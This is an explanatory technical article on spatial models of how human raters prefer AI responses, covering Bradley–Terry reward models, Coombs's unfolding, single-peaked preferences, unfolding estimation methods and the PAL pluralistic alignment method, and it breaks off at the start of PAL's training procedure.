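# Spatial models of rater preferences over AI responses

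## What it means to place raters and responses in one space

A spatial model of preference places people and the things they choose among in one space, and predicts that each person prefers whatever lies nearest to their own position. The psychologist Clyde Coombs worked out the idea around 1950, and political scientists have long used it to describe voters and legislators. Its application to AI is recent. Developers of large language models, which write text in answer to a prompt, ask people to judge the outputs, and those people often disagree. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats spatial models of this disagreement as a link between AI training and two older fields, political science and psychometrics (the measurement of mental attributes). Here, a *rater* is a person who judges an AI model's output, and a *response* is one output to a given prompt, usually a text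 and sometimes an image.

### One score for each response

A rater typically sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that some studies also let raters declare a tie. Developers train a *reward model* on many of these comparisons. This neural network takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the response's score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, which adds a small final layer to a language model to turn its internal representation of the text into one score. Developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly.

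The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each response an even chance. A lead of one point gives the leader a 73% chance, and a lead of three points 95%. Only differences matter: add ten to every score and no prediction changes. To fit the model, developers adjust the network until the choices that raters actually made become as probable as possible, which means maximising the sum of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all comparisons, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser.

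The formula has no symbol for the rater. Suppose that 100 raters compare a long answer with a short one and 70 of them choose the long one. The best-fitting lead for the long answer is $\ln(70/30)$, about 0.85. Every rater might lean mildly towards the long answer and pick the short one three times in ten, or 70 raters might always want the long answer and 30 always want the short one. The fitted lead is the same in both cases, so a developer who looks only at the scores cannot tell whether individual raters are inconsistent or different raters disagree. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, object that current practice assumes one universal preference and models disagreement as noise around it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) similarly objects to compressing conflicting views into one scalar.

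The *PAL* (2024) project page describes a set of comparisons with this split, in which a majority prefers longer summaries and a minority prefers shorter ones. Because its builders assigned each preference by summary length, the set illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the split is among real raters.

One fix is to keep the single score but let raters differ in reliability. CrowdBT, which *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses as a baseline, adds a reliability parameter for each rater and gives less weight to inconsistent ones. This is a sensible way to handle carelessness, but it would treat the 30 raters who want short answers as unreliable because they consistently vote against the majority. Representing their preferences requires a term for what each rater wants.

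### Ideal points and directions

The ideal point model supplies that term as a location. Response $j$ has a position $x_j$, which in practice comes from its *embedding*, the list of numbers by which a neural network represents a text or an image. Rater $i$ has an *ideal point* $a_i$ in the same space. The rater's utility for the response is minus the squared distance between the two:

$$u_i(j) = -\lVert x_j - a_i \rVert^2 .$$

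Utility is highest, at zero, when the response sits exactly on the ideal point, and it falls with distance whichever way the response moves. If these utilities take the place of the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that rater $i$ prefers $j$ to $k$ becomes $\sigma(\lVert x_k-a_i\rVert^2-\lVert x_j-a_i\rVert^2)$. Two responses at nearly the same distance are close to a coin toss, and a large difference in distance makes the choice nearly certain. (Chen and colleagues use the word "reward" for the distance itself, so in their notation lower is better.)

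Multiplying out the square shows where disagreement enters:

$$u_i(j) = -\lVert x_j\rVert^2 + 2\,a_i\cdot x_j - \lVert a_i\rVert^2 .$$

The last part is the same for every response, so it cancels out of any comparison. The first part is a *quality term*, which is the same for all raters. The middle part, the *rater-specific term*, contains everything on which raters differ.

Chen and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that responses have positions in some space, because neural networks already provide embeddings. They consider it a strong assumption that ordinary distance between embeddings reflects how similar people find the responses, so their method learns a transformation of the embeddings along with the ideal points.

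A *direction model*, also called a vector model, gives each rater a list of weights $w_i$ instead of an ideal point, so that $u_i(j) = w_i \cdot x_j$ and more of a feature is always better or always worse for that rater. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds personalised reward models in this form by combining a small set of shared reward functions, using weights for each rater that are non-negative and add up to one. If length is the only feature and a rater prefers a 200-word answer to a 100-word one, a direction model implies that they would like a 400-word answer even more, while an ideal point model allows them to like it more or less than the 200-word answer, depending on their ideal length.

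### Folding a line and unfolding it

Coombs wanted to know how much structure he could find in preference orders alone, without numerical data. *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir by his former student Tversky (1992), explains that Coombs was dissatisfied with the statistical methods of his day because they rested on strong assumptions that nobody could check. His alternative was *unfolding*, which he published in 1950 and set out at length in a 1964 book.

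In the one-dimensional case, people and options are points on the same line. Van Blokland-Vogelesang (1993), in *Unimodal Social Preference Curves in Unidimensional Unfolding*, describes how the line produces a ranking. Folding the line at a person's ideal point puts the options in order of their distance from that point, and this order is the person's ranking. Unfolding is the reverse process, in which the analyst has only the rankings and looks for a line that could have produced all of them.

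Suppose five answers to one question differ only in length, at 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words. Their positions are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so each step doubles the length. One rater has an ideal point at 1.6, or about 150 words, and a second has one at 2.3.

| Answer | Position | Distance from the rater at 1.6 | Distance from the rater at 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 words | 1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
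| 200 words | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 400 words | 3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 800 words | 4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The rater at 1.6 ranks the answers 200, 100, 400, 50, 800. The rater at 2.3 ranks them 200, 400, 100, 800, 50. (With the logistic formula, the rater at 1.6 would choose 200 words over 100 only 55% of the time, and 200 over 800 more than 99% of the time. The rest of the example ignores such slips.)

Now suppose that an analyst has only these two rankings, without the lengths. One ranking would not be enough, because it is compatible with more than one line, which Hettmansperger and Thomas (1973) call a major problem for the theory in *Estimation of J Scales for Unidimensional Unfolding*. Five answers can be arranged along a line in 60 orders, if a line and its mirror image count as one, and the ranking from the rater at 1.6 fits eight of them.

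The second ranking narrows the eight orders to one. The answer farthest from a rater is always at an end of the line. One rater puts 800 last and the other puts 50 last, so these are the ends. By the same reasoning, 200 is in the middle, because among the three remaining answers one rater puts 400 last and the other puts 100 last. At this point two orders remain: 50, 100, 200, 400, 800, and the odd-looking 50, 400, 200, 100, 800.

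Distances rule out the odd-looking line. The rater at 1.6 prefers the 50-word answer to the 800-word one and the other rater prefers the reverse, so the rater at 1.6 must be the closer of the two to the 50-word end. The rater at 1.6 also prefers the 100-word answer to the 400-word one, and the other rater again prefers the reverse. On the odd-looking line, the 100-word answer is nearer the 800-word end than the 400-word answer is, so the rater at 1.6 would also have to be the closer of the two to the 800-word end, which is a contradiction. The analyst has therefore recovered the order from shortest to longest without knowing how long any answer was.

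The rankings also contain some information about spacing. A rater who prefers one answer to another must be on the preferred answer's side of the midpoint between them. The rater at 2.3 prefers 800 to 50, so that rater is beyond the midpoint of 50 and 800. The same rater prefers 200 to 400, and so is short of the midpoint of 200 and 400. The midpoint of 50 and 800 therefore comes before the midpoint of 200 and 400, which implies that the gap between the positions of 400 and 800 is smaller than the gap between those of 50 and 200.

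In word counts, the step from 400 to 800 is 400 words and the step from 50 to 200 is only 150. A line measured in words therefore could not have produced the second ranking, which would need an ideal length both above 425 words and below 300. The first ranking fits such a line, with any ideal between 225 and 250 words, so only the second ranking shows that the common line compresses long answers. The Personality Project's *A Theory of Data*, a textbook chapter that shares its title with Coombs's 1964 book, applies the same inference to how many children people want. If someone ranks two children above three, but five above zero, the distance from zero to two must be greater than the distance from three to five.

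Rankings give a partial ordering of the gaps between points on the line, but not the points' exact positions. Real rankings are also inconsistent, so practical methods fit the line that matches them best.

### Single-peaked preferences

The economist Duncan Black arrived at a related idea in a 1948 paper on how committees vote. *Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009) gives the sort of case he had in mind, in which members choose a number, such as the age at which children may leave school. Each member has a favourite age and likes other ages less the farther they are from it on either side.

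Grofman's *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority* defines a rater's preference curve, drawn over options ordered along an axis, as *single-peaked* if its slope changes sign at most once, from up to down. A curve that only rises or only falls therefore qualifies, such as that of a rater who always prefers the longer answer when answers are ordered by length. A set of rankings is single-peaked if one order of the options makes every rater's curve single-peaked. Sharing one order is the demanding requirement, because any single ranking is single-peaked when the options are ordered from that rater's favourite to their least favourite.

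When raters have ideal points on a line, their preferences are single-peaked, because moving away from the ideal point in either direction always lowers preference. As Tversky points out, nobody on the line can prefer both extremes to the centre, because no point is closer to both ends than to the middle. A rater who prefers both a 50-word answer and an 800-word answer to a 200-word one therefore cannot be placed on the length axis. By van Blokland-Vogelesang's formulas, only 16 of the 120 possible rankings of five options are single-peaked on a given axis, and fixing the distances between the options leaves at most 11. The evenly spaced line in the example allows only eight, because some midpoints between options coincide.

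The guarantee does not hold in reverse, because single-peakedness needs no distances. Along the odd-looking order 50, 400, 200, 100, 800, the rater at 1.6 gives the answers places 4, 3, 1, 2 and 5, and the rater at 2.3 gives them places 5, 2, 1, 3 and 4. Both curves rise to one peak and fall, yet no pair of ideal points on a line with the responses in that order could produce both rankings. Single-peakedness constrains each side of the peak separately, but not how a response on one side compares with a response on the other. *The one-dimensional Euclidean domain* (2015) shows that no finite list of forbidden patterns characterises the rankings that ideal points on a line can produce, although a finite list is enough for single-peaked rankings.

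If a set of rankings is not single-peaked on any axis, ideal points on a line cannot explain it, but ideal points in a plane might. For example, when three responses lie on a line, the middle one is never any rater's last choice. In a plane, the three responses can form a triangle, and each can then be some rater's last choice.

### Three questions for the evidence

Placing raters and AI responses in one space helps only if raters differ in ways that their choices can reveal. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a discouraging result that when raters have different preferences, a finite set of pairwise comparisons does not identify how those preferences are distributed, and that identification takes rankings of three or more responses. Each rater also supplies few comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to place every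 rater's reward in a shared low-dimensional space and estimate the rater's position from a handful of choices. The model can be tested by its *held-out accuracy*, the share of comparisons not used in fitting that it predicts correctly. If individual positions do not raise this accuracy, one ranking shared by all raters may serve just as well.

A second difference between ideal points and directions is whether raters want a middle amount of a quality. Tversky contrasts money, which everyone wants more of, and pain, which everyone wants less of, with temperature and risk, where most people want some intermediate level but differ over which. Coombs explained this preference for a middle level by proposing that the good in a thing satiates while the bad escalates. This explanation seems plausible for length, because extra detail adds less and less as the reading becomes a chore, but less plausible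 for accuracy.

The five answers in the example differed only in length, so length could serve as the axis. A language model's responses to a real prompt differ in length, tone, content and correctness all at once, and there may be no way to order them on one axis so that every rater's preference rises to a single peak and then falls.

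## How positions are estimated from comparisons and ratings

The five answers of different lengths could be put in order by hand because there were so few and their two rankings contained no errors. With more responses and less consistent raters, analysts search for positions numerically. The method depends on what they already know. They may have only the ratings, they may know where the responses lie and need only the ideal points, or they may know the features of each response but not how much each feature matters to raters.

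### Least-squares unfolding and its trivial solutions

Suppose that every one of $n$ raters has scored every one of $m$ responses, and that nobody knows any positions. Least-squares unfolding looks for ideal points $a_i$ and response positions $x_j$ whose distances agree with the scores. A score is not itself a distance, so the method converts each one into a target distance $\gamma_{ij}$, which is smaller for a better score, and then minimises the mean squared mismatch:

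$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\gamma_{ij}-\lVert x_j-a_i\rVert\big)^2 .$$

Fitting the model includes converting each rater's scores into targets. If the analyst trusts only the order of the scores, the computer can use any targets that respect that order, ties included, and it picks the ones that are easiest to match.

The easiest targets to match are all equal. If every rater sits at one point, every response sits at another point one unit away, and every target is one, the mismatch is zero whatever scores the raters gave. *Advances in multidimensional unfolding* (Busing, 2010) calls this an absolutely degenerate solution and proves, in a chapter adapted from a 2005 paper by Busing, Groenen and Heiser, that one exists exactly when the conversion may both stretch the targets and add a constant to them. Rankings always allow both operations, and so do ratings whose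 zero is arbitrary, such as marks from one to seven. The trivial solution disappears only if the analyst can treat scores as proportional to distances, which few rating scales justify.

Degenerate solutions can be mistaken for findings. Busing reanalysed a survey in which beer drinkers rated nine breweries on 26 attributes, treating the attributes as raters. One older method, designed to avoid degeneracy by giving less weight to large dissimilarities, put all the breweries at the centre of a circle and the attributes around its edge. The fit was perfect, but every attribute was equally far from every brewery.

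To prevent degenerate solutions, Kruskal and Carroll proposed in 1969 dividing the mismatch by the variance of the distances. Equal distances have no variance, so the ratio should become very large near a degenerate solution. In practice it often does not, because the mismatch also shrinks to zero there, and de Leeuw showed in 1983 that the ratio can stay low. Busing and Van Deun, in *Unfolding Degeneracies' History*, report Heiser's conjecture that published solutions probably looked meaningful only because the analysts had stopped the computation too early.

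Busing and his co-authors replaced the variance with the coefficient of variation, $\upsilon$, which is the standard deviation of the targets divided by their mean. Their method minimises

$$(\sigma^2)^{\lambda}\left(1+\frac{\omega}{\upsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ and $\omega$ set the strength of the penalty, and they recommend 0.5 for both. Take one rater with targets of 1, 2 and 3, and another with targets of 101, 102 and 103. The variance is the same for both, although the second rater is almost equally far from all three responses. The coefficient of variation is 0.41 for the first and 0.008 for the second. With $\omega=0.5$, the factor in brackets is 4 in one case and about 7,800 in the other, so the computation steers away from nearly equal distances. If the method converts each rater's scores separately, the penalty is an average over raters, and one rater with nearly equal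 targets is enough to raise it.

In a simulation, Busing placed 30 raters and 15 responses at random in a plane and tried to recover their positions from error-free distances, starting from random guesses. When he used only the order of each rater's distances, the recommended settings recovered the true arrangement 98% of the time. When he applied a single conversion to all raters' distances, which imposes many more constraints, random starts succeeded only 10% of the time, probably because the search more often stopped at a local optimum.

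The penalty can also distort the solution. When Busing added errors to the distances, weak penalties failed to prevent degenerate solutions, and strong ones pushed each rater's targets towards equal steps. A ranking does not show whether the gap between a rater's first and second choices equals the gap between the second and third, so with a strong penalty, part of the spacing in the solution comes from the method rather than the raters' rankings.

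### A probability model for agreement

Psychologists who study attitudes usually ask people how far they agree with a statement, and a person can reject a moderate statement because their own view lies to either side of it. The generalized graded unfolding model accounts for both possibilities in the probability it assigns to each answer. Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin described the model in a 1998 report, *The Generalized Graded Unfolding Model*, and a 2000 journal article, *A General Item Response Theory Model for Unfolding Unidimensional Polytomous Responses*.

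For an AI response, the question might be "Is this a good answer?", with "no" and "yes" as the options and length as the axis. The model assumes four hidden answers: "no, it is too long", "yes, though slightly long", "yes, though slightly short" and "no, it is too short". A rater whose ideal length is far below the response's length is most likely to hold the first, and as the ideal length increases, the most likely hidden answer moves down the list. The analyst sees only "yes" or "no", so the model adds up the probabilities of the two hidden answers behind each option. *Measuring religious morality using very limited poll responses* (2018) describes the same pairing as endorsing an option from the left or the right end of the line.

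In general, let the options run from 0, the strongest disagreement, to $C$, the strongest agreement, and let $M=2C+1$. For a rater at $a$ and a response at $x$, *Fitting item response unfolding models to Likert-scale data using mirt in R* gives a formula equivalent to

$$P(z)=\frac{e^{\beta[z(a-x)-T_z]}+e^{\beta[(M-z)(a-x)-T_z]}}{\sum_{w=0}^{C}\left(e^{\beta[w(a-x)-T_w]}+e^{\beta[(M-w)(a-x)-T_w]}\right)},\qquad T_z=\sum_{k=0}^{z}\tau_k,\quad \tau_0=0 .$$

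The two terms in the numerator represent the two hidden thoughts behind option $z$. The number $\beta$ controls how sharply agreement depends on position, and the thresholds $\tau_k$ control how readily raters use each option. Both can differ from response to response. *Co-occurring dominance and ideal point processes* notes that if the thresholds are negative and in increasing order, each option is the most probable somewhere on the line.

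With $\beta=1$ and $\tau_1=-1$, the four thoughts in the yes-or-no question have weights $1$, $e^{(a-x)+1}$, $e^{2(a-x)+1}$ and $e^{3(a-x)}$. The probability that a rater says yes is 73% when their ideal point coincides with the response, 57% at a distance of one, 29% at two and 5% at four, on either side. The response curve therefore has a single peak, at the position of the response.

Roberts and his co-authors fit the generalized graded unfolding model by marginal maximum likelihood, which estimates the responses' parameters while averaging over an assumed distribution of raters' ideal points. Analysts can then estimate each rater's ideal point. *Estimating the Multidimensional Generalized Graded Unfolding Model with Covariates* extends the model to several dimensions and fits it by Bayesian methods.

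The shape of the curve makes the wording of the question important. If the question were "Is this answer a bad length?", raters at both ends of the axis would say yes and those near the answer would say no, so the curve would have a valley instead of a peak. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) argues that the graded unfolding model cannot represent a statement with which both extremes strongly agree, and that its results therefore depend heavily on how the researcher phrases each item. An analyst could reverse the coding of such a question, but would first have to know which questions need it. (Whether a curve with a peak describes real raters better than one that only rises is a separate, empirical matter.)

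### Comparisons when the responses have known positions

If the positions of the responses are already known, only the ideal points remain to be estimated, and each comparison has a simple geometric meaning. Rater $i$ prefers response $j$ to response $k$ when $\lVert x_j-a_i\rVert^2<\lVert x_k-a_i\rVert^2$. Multiplying out both sides and cancelling $\lVert a_i\rVert^2$ leaves

$$2\,a_i\cdot(x_j-x_k) > \lVert x_j\rVert^2-\lVert x_k\rVert^2 .$$

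The unknown $a_i$ appears only to the first power, so the boundary between the two preferences is flat. It is a point on a line, a straight line in a plane, and a *hyperplane* in higher dimensions. The boundary passes through the midpoint between the two responses, perpendicular to the segment joining them. If the rater chooses $j$, the ideal point lies on $j$'s side of the boundary.

In this example, each response is a point in a plane, where the first coordinate is length and the second is how technical the language is. Response A is short and plain, at (0, 0). B is long and plain, at (4, 0), and C is short and technical, at (0, 2). The rater's ideal point is $(p,q)$.

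- The rater prefers B to A, so $8p>16$, which means $p>2$.
- The rater prefers C to A, so $4q>4$, which means $q>1$.
- The rater prefers B to C, so $8p-4q>12$, which means $q<2p-3$.

Together, these choices confine the ideal point to a wedge whose corner is at (2, 1), and every point in the wedge produces the ranking B, C, A.

If a fourth response, D, is added at (3, 1), the rater must prefer it to both A and C, because every point in the wedge satisfies the conditions for those preferences, $3p+q>5$ and $3p-q>3$. The rater prefers D to B if $q>p-3$, but the wedge has points on both sides of that line. Of the three comparisons involving D, the analyst therefore needs to ask the rater only about the one with B.

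In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) studied how many questions it takes to learn one rater's complete ranking of $m$ responses in $d$ dimensions. Their procedure goes through the responses in random order and reduces the number of questions by asking the rater about a pair only when earlier answers don't already determine the result.

Without any geometry, $m$ responses have $m!$ possible rankings. Each comparison can at best halve the number that remain, so finding a rater's ranking takes on the order of $m\log m$ comparisons. Geometry rules out most rankings. The boundaries between all pairs of responses divide a $d$-dimensional space into regions, one for each ranking that an ideal point can produce, and the number of regions grows only like $m^{2d}$. Ten responses have 3,628,800 rankings, but ideal points in a plane can produce at most 916 of them,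 by a recursion that Jamieson and Nowak take from Coombs. The minimum number of comparisons therefore falls from 22 to 10. For 100 responses in a plane, it falls from 525 to 24.

The procedure comes close to this minimum because the rater's region quickly becomes small. After $k$ responses, the ideal point is known to lie in one of roughly $k^{2d}$ regions. The boundary between a new response and an old one crosses only about $k^{2(d-1)}$ of them, so the chance that it crosses the rater's region is on the order of $d/k^2$. The new response can be compared with $k$ old ones, so the expected number of open questions is on the order of $d/k$. Summing over all $m$ responses gives about $d\log m$. In Jamieson and Nowak's simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the procedure never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum.

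If pairs are chosen at random, finding a rater's exact ranking can require asking about nearly all of them. In $d$ dimensions, the positions that produce the same ranking form a region with at least $d$ boundaries. Each boundary corresponds to a pair, and the analyst has to ask about all of these pairs. In ten dimensions, asking about a random 90% of all pairs therefore identifies the whole ranking at most 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). An approximate ranking needs far fewer comparisons and is usually good enough to predict a rater's next choice.

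The figure of $d\log m$ is an average over all the rankings the geometry permits, and it assumes error-free answers. For some arrangements in two or more dimensions, a rater may have to answer at least $m-1$ questions. Errors are a more common problem. Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps if mistakes are random, but a rater may make the same mistake each time. For that case, Jamieson and Nowak infer the answer from the rater's comparisons of the two items with others that probably rank between them.

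A test of this version used human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals are, taking each signal in turn as the reference point and ranking the others by similarity to it. In two dimensions, the procedure used 14.5% of the comparisons and put 31% of all pairs in the wrong order. Positions fitted to the complete data still put 23% in the wrong order, so most of the error came from representing the judgements in two dimensions rather than from using few comparisons.

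### Learning the distance as well

A position in an embedding does not determine which differences matter to people. A rater may like technical language in a short answer and plain language in a long one. Ordinary distance cannot express this because it makes the best level of technicality the same at every length. In *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, Xu and Davenport (2020) give the example of a shoe buyer whose preferred material changes with the price.

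They replace ordinary distance with a *Mahalanobis distance*, which weights features and their combinations by a matrix $M$:

$$\lVert x-a\rVert_M^2=(x-a)^{\top}M(x-a).$$

The diagonal entries of $M$ set how much each feature counts, and the off-diagonal entries let features interact. $M$ must be positive semidefinite so that squared distances are never negative. The analyst now has to estimate both $M$ and the ideal points from the comparisons.

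The difficulty is that the two unknowns multiply each other. For rater $i$ and responses $j$ and $k$, the difference in squared distance is

$$x_j^{\top}Mx_j-x_k^{\top}Mx_k-2\,a_i^{\top}M(x_j-x_k).$$

The term $a_i^{\top}Ma_i$ has cancelled, but the product of $a_i$ and $M$ remains. Xu and Davenport exploit the cancellation to estimate the matrix for a single rater first and then solve for the ideal point. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, treat many raters together, with one matrix for all of them, and give the product a name of its own, $v_i=-2Ma_i$. The rater then prefers $j$ to $k$ when

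$$x_j^{\top}Mx_j-x_k^{\top}Mx_k+v_i\cdot(x_j-x_k)<0 .$$

Both $M$ and $v_i$ now appear only to the first power. With a suitable measure of error, the fitting problem is convex, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. If $M$ has an inverse, the analyst then recovers the ideal point as $a_i=-\tfrac12M^{-1}v_i$.

After the substitution, the ideal-point model is a direction model with an added quality term, $x^{\top}Mx$. The numbers in $v_i$ act like the direction model's weights with the sign reversed, and setting $M$ to zero leaves only the direction model.

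Sharing $M$ makes it affordable. A symmetric matrix in $d$ dimensions has $d(d+1)/2$ unknown entries, and each of the $K$ raters adds $d$ more unknowns. Even if every comparison revealed the exact difference in squared distance, the average rater would need to supply at least

$$d+\frac{d(d+1)}{2K}$$

comparisons. Canal and colleagues construct a set of questions that reaches this minimum.

| Number of raters | Comparisons per rater, 10 dimensions | Comparisons per rater, 100 dimensions |
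|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 5,150 |
| 10 | 15.5 | 605 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 150.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 105.1 |

Once there are about as many raters as dimensions, each rater must answer on the order of $d$ comparisons instead of $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Adding more raters cannot reduce this below $d$, because each rater's ideal point must be estimated from that rater's own answers. The comparisons must also cover at least 66 different responses in ten dimensions and 5,151 in a hundred.

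Real raters reveal only which response they prefer, and they make mistakes. Canal and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed for good predictions still grows like $d+d^2/K$ per rater, apart from logarithmic factors. If only $r$ combinations of features matter, the number falls to the order of $r$ per rater. Their proof of this result assumes at least on the order of $d^2$ raters, although they believe about $d$ would be enough.

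They tested the method on 48 people who had compared every pair of 37 colours. Each colour had three coordinates, in a system designed so that colours the same distance apart look equally different. The method predicted held-out choices markedly better with a learned $M$ than with ordinary distance in these coordinates, so equal visual differences evidently did not correspond to equal differences in preference. The learned matrix gave most of its weight to lightness.

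The same test checked the assumption that everyone shares one matrix. A shared matrix predicted slightly better than a separate one for each person when each had made fewer than 20 comparisons, but separate matrices did better with many comparisons, which suggests that the 48 people did not all weigh the features alike. A shared matrix is a compromise that improves predictions when each rater answers few questions, especially in high dimensions, where separate matrices would need on the order of $d^2$ answers from each person.

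### What the data cannot determine

When unfolding starts without any known positions, it can recover at most the arrangement of the points relative to each other. Shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole space leaves every distance unchanged, as *Unfolding-Model-Based Visualization* (2020) explains, so preference data cannot distinguish between the resulting versions. The axes therefore have no built-in meaning, and an analyst who labels one "length" has to justify the label by looking at the responses.

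Rankings do not determine the scale, because doubling every distance leaves them unchanged. Xu and Davenport similarly note that error-free comparisons determine $M$ only up to a constant factor. A logistic model of choice does determine the scale, because larger distances in the model imply more consistent choices. The scale then measures how consistent raters are, so a careless group will appear closer together than a careful group with the same tastes.

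If responses have known coordinates, shifts and rotations are no longer a problem, but some parts of an ideal point may still be impossible to estimate. Where $M$ gives no weight to a feature, the analyst cannot estimate a rater's ideal level of that feature, but this does little harm because the feature has no effect on the rater's choices.

Raters outside the range of the responses are a more serious problem. On the line of five answers from 50 to 800 words, anyone whose ideal is beyond the midpoint between the two longest answers, at about 566 words, ranks them from longest to shortest, so a rater who wants 600 words and one who wants 6,000 give the same ranking. The logistic model can separate them only by how consistently they choose. It implies that the first rater picks 800 words over 400 about 54% of the time and the second almost always, but a very careful rater who wants 600 words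 could also pick 800 almost always.

For such a rater, the data support only a direction, "longer is better within this range". Jamieson and Nowak observe that the distance model contains the direction model. This is because ranking by distance becomes ranking by direction as an ideal point moves to infinity. Some degenerate solutions are similar. In *Interpreting degenerate solutions in unfolding by use of the vector model*, Van Deun, Groenen and colleagues use the direction model to interpret a common type in which a few raters lie far from a compact cluster of all the other points.

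Canal and colleagues suggest that a generative model could synthesise an item exactly at a user's ideal point, which would be that user's favourite. But for the rater who ranked five answers from longest to shortest, the estimated position depends mostly on the fitting method's limits on large values, so an answer generated there could be far too long. Adding a 1,600-word answer to the comparisons would help narrow the estimate, because a rater who wants 600 words would prefer the 800-word answer to it.

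### Why AI preference data call for an embedding

Busing's method needs many raters to score the same items. This is easy to arrange with nine breweries but harder with a language model that can write new text for every prompt. If 1,000 raters make 20 comparisons each, and every comparison uses two newly generated responses, there are 20,000 choices and 40,000 responses. Placing the responses in a plane would then mean estimating 80,000 coordinates for the responses alone from those 20,000 choices.

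When no two raters judge the same response, unfolding can fit the data perfectly wherever it places the raters' ideal points. The analyst can put each winning response at its rater's ideal point and each losing response somewhere else. The data therefore can't determine the raters' positions relative to each other or the position of a new response. Unfolding needs overlap between raters, but overlap isn't sufficient, because any set of rankings can be fit exactly with enough dimensions, as Zeitlin and Coupette (2025) recall in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*.

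An embedding computes a response's position from its text, so the number of unknowns no longer grows with the number of responses. Raters who have never seen the same response may still be linked by similar ones. However, embeddings have many dimensions. If the embedding has 1,000 coordinates, a full matrix $M$ has 500,500 unknown entries and each rater has another 1,000, which is far too many to estimate from 20,000 choices. If only five combinations of coordinates matter, the matrix has roughly 5,000 unknowns and the raters have 5,000 between them. That many can be estimated, though 20 comparisons per rater are barely enough.

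Restricting $M$ this way is equivalent to projecting the embedding onto five new axes and using ordinary distance there. The *PAL* method of Chen and colleagues is a method of this kind. These methods all depend on what the embedding preserves. If one wrong digit in an otherwise good answer barely changes its embedding, the correct and incorrect versions have almost the same position, and the model predicts that every rater is nearly indifferent between them.

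## The case for ideal points

The main reason to give each rater an ideal point is that a response can have too much of a good quality. An answer can be too long as well as too short, and it can also be too technical, cautious or friendly, or not enough so. For a rater who wants a middle amount, a direction model is wrong on one side of the peak. This error does more damage when scores guide training, because training pushes a language model towards whatever scores highest. If a rater's score keeps rising with length, the highest-scoring answer is the longest one the language model can write, whereas with an ideal point at 200 words the score peaks there.

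Ideal points can also predict choices between responses that nobody has judged. A table with one score per response has no entry for a new response, but Chen and colleagues point out that a rater's ideal point, once learned, predicts the choice between any two responses whose positions are known. If many raters have helped establish those positions, a new rater needs to answer only a few questions for their ideal point to be estimated in the same space.

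A direction model can also score unseen responses if it computes its features from an embedding. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) adapts such a model to a new rater by fitting only that rater's weights. Unlike direction models, ideal point models can represent a preference for a middle amount of a feature. Testing predictions on new responses and new raters is still important, because a spatial model that failed these tests would be of little use for AI responses.

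### Raters as mixtures of prototypes

Chen and colleagues designed PAL, short for "pluralistic alignment", to apply ideal points to the output of AI models. They released a first version in 2024 and presented a fuller one at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. PAL assumes that raters' tastes overlap, so it does not estimate every ideal point from scratch. It learns $K$ *prototypes* $p_1,\dots,p_K$, which are ideal points shared by the whole population, and describes each rater as a mixture of them:

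$$a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,p_k,\qquad w_{ik}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}=1 .$$

If the two prototypes on the earlier line of five answers are at position 1 (100 words) and position 3 (400 words), the rater at 1.6 has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the rater at 2.3 has weights of 0.35 and 0.65. Because the weights add up to one, PAL has to find only one number for each rater.

A few comparisons narrow this number down. If a new rater prefers 100 words to 400, the ideal point is below 2, so the weight on the 400-word prototype is less than a half. If the same rater prefers 200 words to 100, the ideal point is above 1.5, so the weight is more than a quarter. With two prototypes, we would still have to find only one number per rater, even in an embedding with 1,000 coordinates.

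PAL comes in two forms. In the formulas for both, a higher utility is better, which reverses the original notation. Let $c$ be the embedding of the prompt and $x_j$ the embedding of response $j$. In PAL-A, the utility is minus a squared distance:

$$u_i(j)=-\lVert f(x_j,c)-f(a_i)\rVert^2 .$$

The function $f$ is a neural network that all raters share. It learns a space in which ordinary distance matches people's preferences. Each rater has the same ideal point for every prompt. This could still accommodate someone who wants 50 words on one question and 800 on another, because $f$ takes in the prompt along with the response, so one of its coordinates could represent something like length relative to what the question calls for.

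PAL-B lets the target itself depend on the prompt. Each prototype is now a function $g_k$ that turns a prompt into a target, and the utility is an inner product:

$$u_i(j)=f(x_j)\cdot z_i(c),\qquad z_i(c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,g_k(c).$$

The networks $f$ and $g_k$ output vectors of length one, so a response's score from a single prototype depends only on the angle between them. Reversing the sign of the original formula makes no difference, because the networks can learn the reversed targets equally well. PAL-B can be read as a direction model as well as a nearest-point model, so good results for it are weaker evidence for ideal points than good results for PAL-A.

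Training starts from random values and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of comparisons from all raters.
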